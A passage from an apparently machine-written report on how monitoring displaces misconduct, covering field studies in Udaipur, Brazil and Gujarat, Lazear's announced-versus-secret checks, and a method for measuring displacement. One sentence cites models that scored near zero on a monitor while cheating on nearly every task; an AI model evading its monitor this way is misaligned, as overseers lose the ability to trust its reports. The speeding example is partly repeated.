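Whoever is in charge also has to keep imposing the consequences. Two programmes in Udaipur, a rural district in the Indian state of Rajasthan, recorded staff attendance with tamper-resistant devices and tied pay to the records. Both involved the charity Seva Mandir, but only one lasted.

Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012), in *Incentives Work*, studied the charity's single-teacher informal schools. They randomly chose 60 of 120 schools and gave each teacher a camera with a tamper-proof date and time stamp. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of every school day. A teacher who worked 20 days in a month earned 1,000 rupees. Each day above or below 20 added or subtracted 50 rupees, with a minimum monthly pay of 500.

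The researchers measured the effect by visiting schools in both groups unannounced, rather than relying on the photographs. *Monitoring Works* (Duflo and Hanna, 2005), an earlier report on the experiment, gives teacher absence rates of 42% in the comparison schools and 22% in the schools with cameras.

A teacher could have met the camera requirement by turning up twice a day without teaching in between, so the visits were also used to check for this. When schools were open, teachers were as likely to be teaching in schools with cameras as in those without, so the extra days seem to have been ordinary school days. After a year, pupils in the schools with cameras scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests. Teachers were not paid for test results, so they had no financial reason to inflate the scores.

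*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes an improvement that did not last. The NGO Seva Mandir recorded the attendance of government nurses at village health centres, and the district's health administration agreed to cut the pay of those who were absent most often. At first the nurses came to work much more regularly. After a few months, however, the administration let them claim more and more "exempt days", on which they supposedly had duties elsewhere. About 18 months after the programme began, it no longer had any effect.

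The nurses' attendance records continued throughout, but an exemption excused an absence and removed the penalty for it. Anyone who counted only unexcused absences could have thought the programme was still working.

The main difference was probably who controlled the penalty. Seva Mandir ran the schools and set the teachers' pay, so it could enforce the attendance it wanted. It could only report nurses' absences to an administration that had less interest in punishing them. But the comparison between the programmes is not an experiment, and the two groups differed in other ways. Nurses had some duties outside the health centre, which made exemptions easier to justify, and as government employees they may have had more influence over their superiors than the teachers did.

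### Repeated audits in Brazil

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities to audit by public lottery. Auditors examined how each chosen municipality had spent federal money. The lottery picked some municipalities more than once, and *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares municipalities that had already had an audit with others that were having their first. The lottery had selected both groups, so they should otherwise have been similar on average.

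Corruption was 8% lower in the Brazilian municipalities that had been audited before. This is the opposite of the bomb-crater effect, in which taxpayers in the laboratory cheat more after an audit. Olken found a much larger effect in Indonesia, a 30% reduction in missing money, but the villages there knew before they started building that an audit was coming, whereas the Brazilian estimate measures the effect that remained years after an audit.

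The reduction in corruption could have come from voters replacing corrupt mayors, from mayors behaving better to win re-election, or from mayors fearing consequences unrelated to elections, such as prosecution. Avis and colleagues estimated a model of politicians' choices to separate these effects, and attributed most of the reduction to mayors' fear of such consequences. Mayors had good reason to be afraid, because an earlier audit also made later legal action against corruption in the municipality about 20% more likely.

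The division between explanations depends on the model's assumptions. The 8% figure comes from what auditors found on a later visit, so a municipality that had learned where auditors look could have moved its corruption to places they were less likely to check. The rise in legal action makes real deterrence plausible, but ruling out such displacement would require a measurement like Olken's core samples.

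### Whether to announce checks

A principal that can impose penalties must still decide how much to tell agents about its checks. Edward Lazear (2006) analysed this choice in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*. Suppose a road is ten miles long and drivers gain $30 from each mile on which they speed. Police catch everyone who speeds on a patrolled mile and fine them $100 for that mile.

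Suppose drivers on a ten-mile road gain $30 from each mile they speed, and the fine for being caught on any mile is $100. If police secretly patrol two of the ten miles, a speeding driver has a 20% chance of a fine on each mile. The expected fine is $20, less than the $30 gain, so everybody speeds along the whole road. If police announce which two miles they patrol, drivers slow down there and speed on the other eight.

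If police can patrol four miles, secret patrols work better than announced ones. Secret patrols make the expected fine $40, and drivers slow down everywhere. If police announce the locations, drivers slow down only on those four miles. Secrecy becomes the better choice once police can patrol more than three miles, because the expected fine then exceeds the gain from speeding.

Police who can patrol only two miles of road could deter more speeding by announcing that both patrols will be within a particular six-mile stretch, without saying where. Speeding drivers would then face a one-in-three chance of a fine on each of those miles, or an expected fine of about $33 per mile, so they slow down on all six.

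Lazear applied the same reasoning to school tests. Pupils who find learning hard may give up if anything could be on the test, but will learn more if the teacher tells them what to study. Pupils who learn easily will study the whole subject if they don't know what will be tested, so announcing the questions would make them learn less.

The air monitors that sampled every sixth day on a published schedule worked like the announced patrols. They made the sampled days slightly cleaner and had no apparent effect on the others. A secret schedule would have been better only if a one-in-six chance of being measured had been enough to change behaviour. Otherwise, secrecy would have removed even the small improvement on sampled days.

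Secret checks also deter only if agents believe the principal will carry them out. Police whose secret patrols catch nobody are tempted to cut back, as in Tsebelis's inspection game. Drivers can see an announced patrol but can only guess how many secret ones there are. A principal can reduce the problem by publishing the rate of checks, but not their timing or location, and later publishing how many it carried out. The reformed scheme in Gujarat took the first of these steps, as auditors knew that the colleges would re-check 20% of readings but not which ones.

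### The cost in goodwill

Monitoring may also reduce good conduct that nobody required. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this in a laboratory experiment with pairs of students. One student, the agent, had 120 points and decided how many to give up. The other, the principal, received two points for each point the agent gave up. Before the agent decided, the principal could set a minimum or leave the choice free.

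A purely selfish agent would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if the principal imposed one, so a selfish principal should always impose a minimum. But many agents were generous, and they gave less when the principal imposed one. With a minimum of 10 points, agents gave an average of 17.5, compared with 23 when left free. The minimum forced the least generous agents to give more, but the others reduced their giving by a larger amount. With a minimum of 20, agents gave about 25 points, compared with 27 when left free, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

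Many agents said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. They did not react this way when the experimenters imposed it instead of the principal, so they seem to have resented the principal's choice rather than the restriction itself.

Later experiments found a weaker effect. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment in *Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension*. Some agents again gave less under control, but the reduction was usually too small to make control a bad choice for the principal. Schnedler and Vadovic (2011), in *Legitimacy of Control*, found that the hidden cost shrank or disappeared when agents had reason to consider the control legitimate, for example because it did not single out one person or protected the principal's property.

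This is another reason to use random checks that apply to everyone. It also suggests that hidden costs should matter least where monitoring enforces a rule that most people accept. If a plant pays its auditor to report false readings, monitoring has little goodwill to damage. The risk is greater in jobs that depend on effort nobody can specify in advance, such as teaching. The cameras in Udaipur don't seem to have caused this problem, since the monitored teachers taught as much per visit as their colleagues and their pupils learned more. But those teachers also received money for attending, which may have offset any resentment.

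### How to tell improvement from displacement

None of these studies could have shown that conduct improved from the monitor's own records alone. A principal that wants to know whether its monitoring works can use a similar method on a smaller scale, preferably before the monitoring starts.

It should begin by listing what agents could do instead of complying, as in the waste hauler's case. The list should include ways to weaken the monitoring, such as the nurses' exemptions and the Chinese cities' contracts, and ways to avoid being monitored, such as reporting revenue just under Spain's threshold for closer checks.

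Few principals can measure every item on such a list, so they should start with the items that are worth most to the agent and have no natural limit, such as the costs on Ecuadorian tax returns. Asking the people being monitored can also help, as Carrillo and colleagues did in Ecuador.

#### Measuring what the monitor misses

The next step is to independently check some of the unmonitored conduct before and after the monitoring begins. Random samples are often the cheapest option, such as samples of loads at the landfill or of activity that OpenAI's probes don't flag. The monitor's own score can't replace these samples, because Zhou and Tao's models could score almost zero while cheating on nearly every task.

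The sample may need to be surprisingly large. In the invented town described at the start of this report, inspections reduced dumped loads from 100 to 40 a month, while misdeclared loads rose from 20 to 65. Suppose the landfill accepts 1,000 loads a month and a research team opens 400 of them in the month before inspections begin and 400 in the month after. Its estimate of the rise will be 45 loads on average, with a margin of error of about 22. Dividing that range by the 60 fewer dumped loads gives a displacement share between 0.4 and 1.1. The team has good evidence that some misconduct moved, but it can't tell whether the displacement cancelled the whole gain. To find out, it would have to open more loads or continue for several months.

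The town also needs a comparison. In the earlier example, comparison with a similar town without inspections showed that inspections accounted for only 30 of the 45 extra loads. A principal that plans to monitor everybody can still create a comparison by starting in a random half of its districts and adding the rest later.

#### Comparing the gain with the cost

A displacement share below 1 doesn't guarantee that monitoring is worthwhile, because monitoring costs money and the two kinds of misconduct may do different amounts of harm. The net gain is

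(fall in monitored misconduct × harm of each case) − (rise in unmonitored misconduct × harm of each case) − cost of monitoring.

Suppose a dumped load costs the town $500 to clean up, a misdeclared load does $400 of damage, and the inspections cost $10,000 a month. The fall in dumping saves $30,000 a month and the extra misdeclared loads cost $12,000, so the net gain after paying for the inspections is $8,000 a month.

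The town would break even if the inspections had caused 50 extra misdeclared loads instead of 30, a displacement share of 0.83. To judge whether the inspections are worthwhile, the town only needs to know whether the true share is above or below 0.83. They probably are, but the margin of error is 22 loads, so the true increase could be as high as 52, which is just above the break-even point.

The same calculation helps with violations that nobody has measured. If each of these also does $400 of damage, 20 a month would use up the remaining $8,000. The town can then judge whether haulers could plausibly commit that many. It should also repeat the measurement, because people may take time to find another way to cheat. A six-month study would have missed the collapse of the nurses' programme.

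Duflo and colleagues attempted such a comparison for Gujarat. They estimated that the reformed audits cost about $1,300 per plant, including the re-checks and what plants spent on pollution equipment, and that the reduction in pollution was worth about $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, partly because they left out the plants' running costs for reducing pollution. But a fifth of the estimated benefit would still cover the costs they counted.
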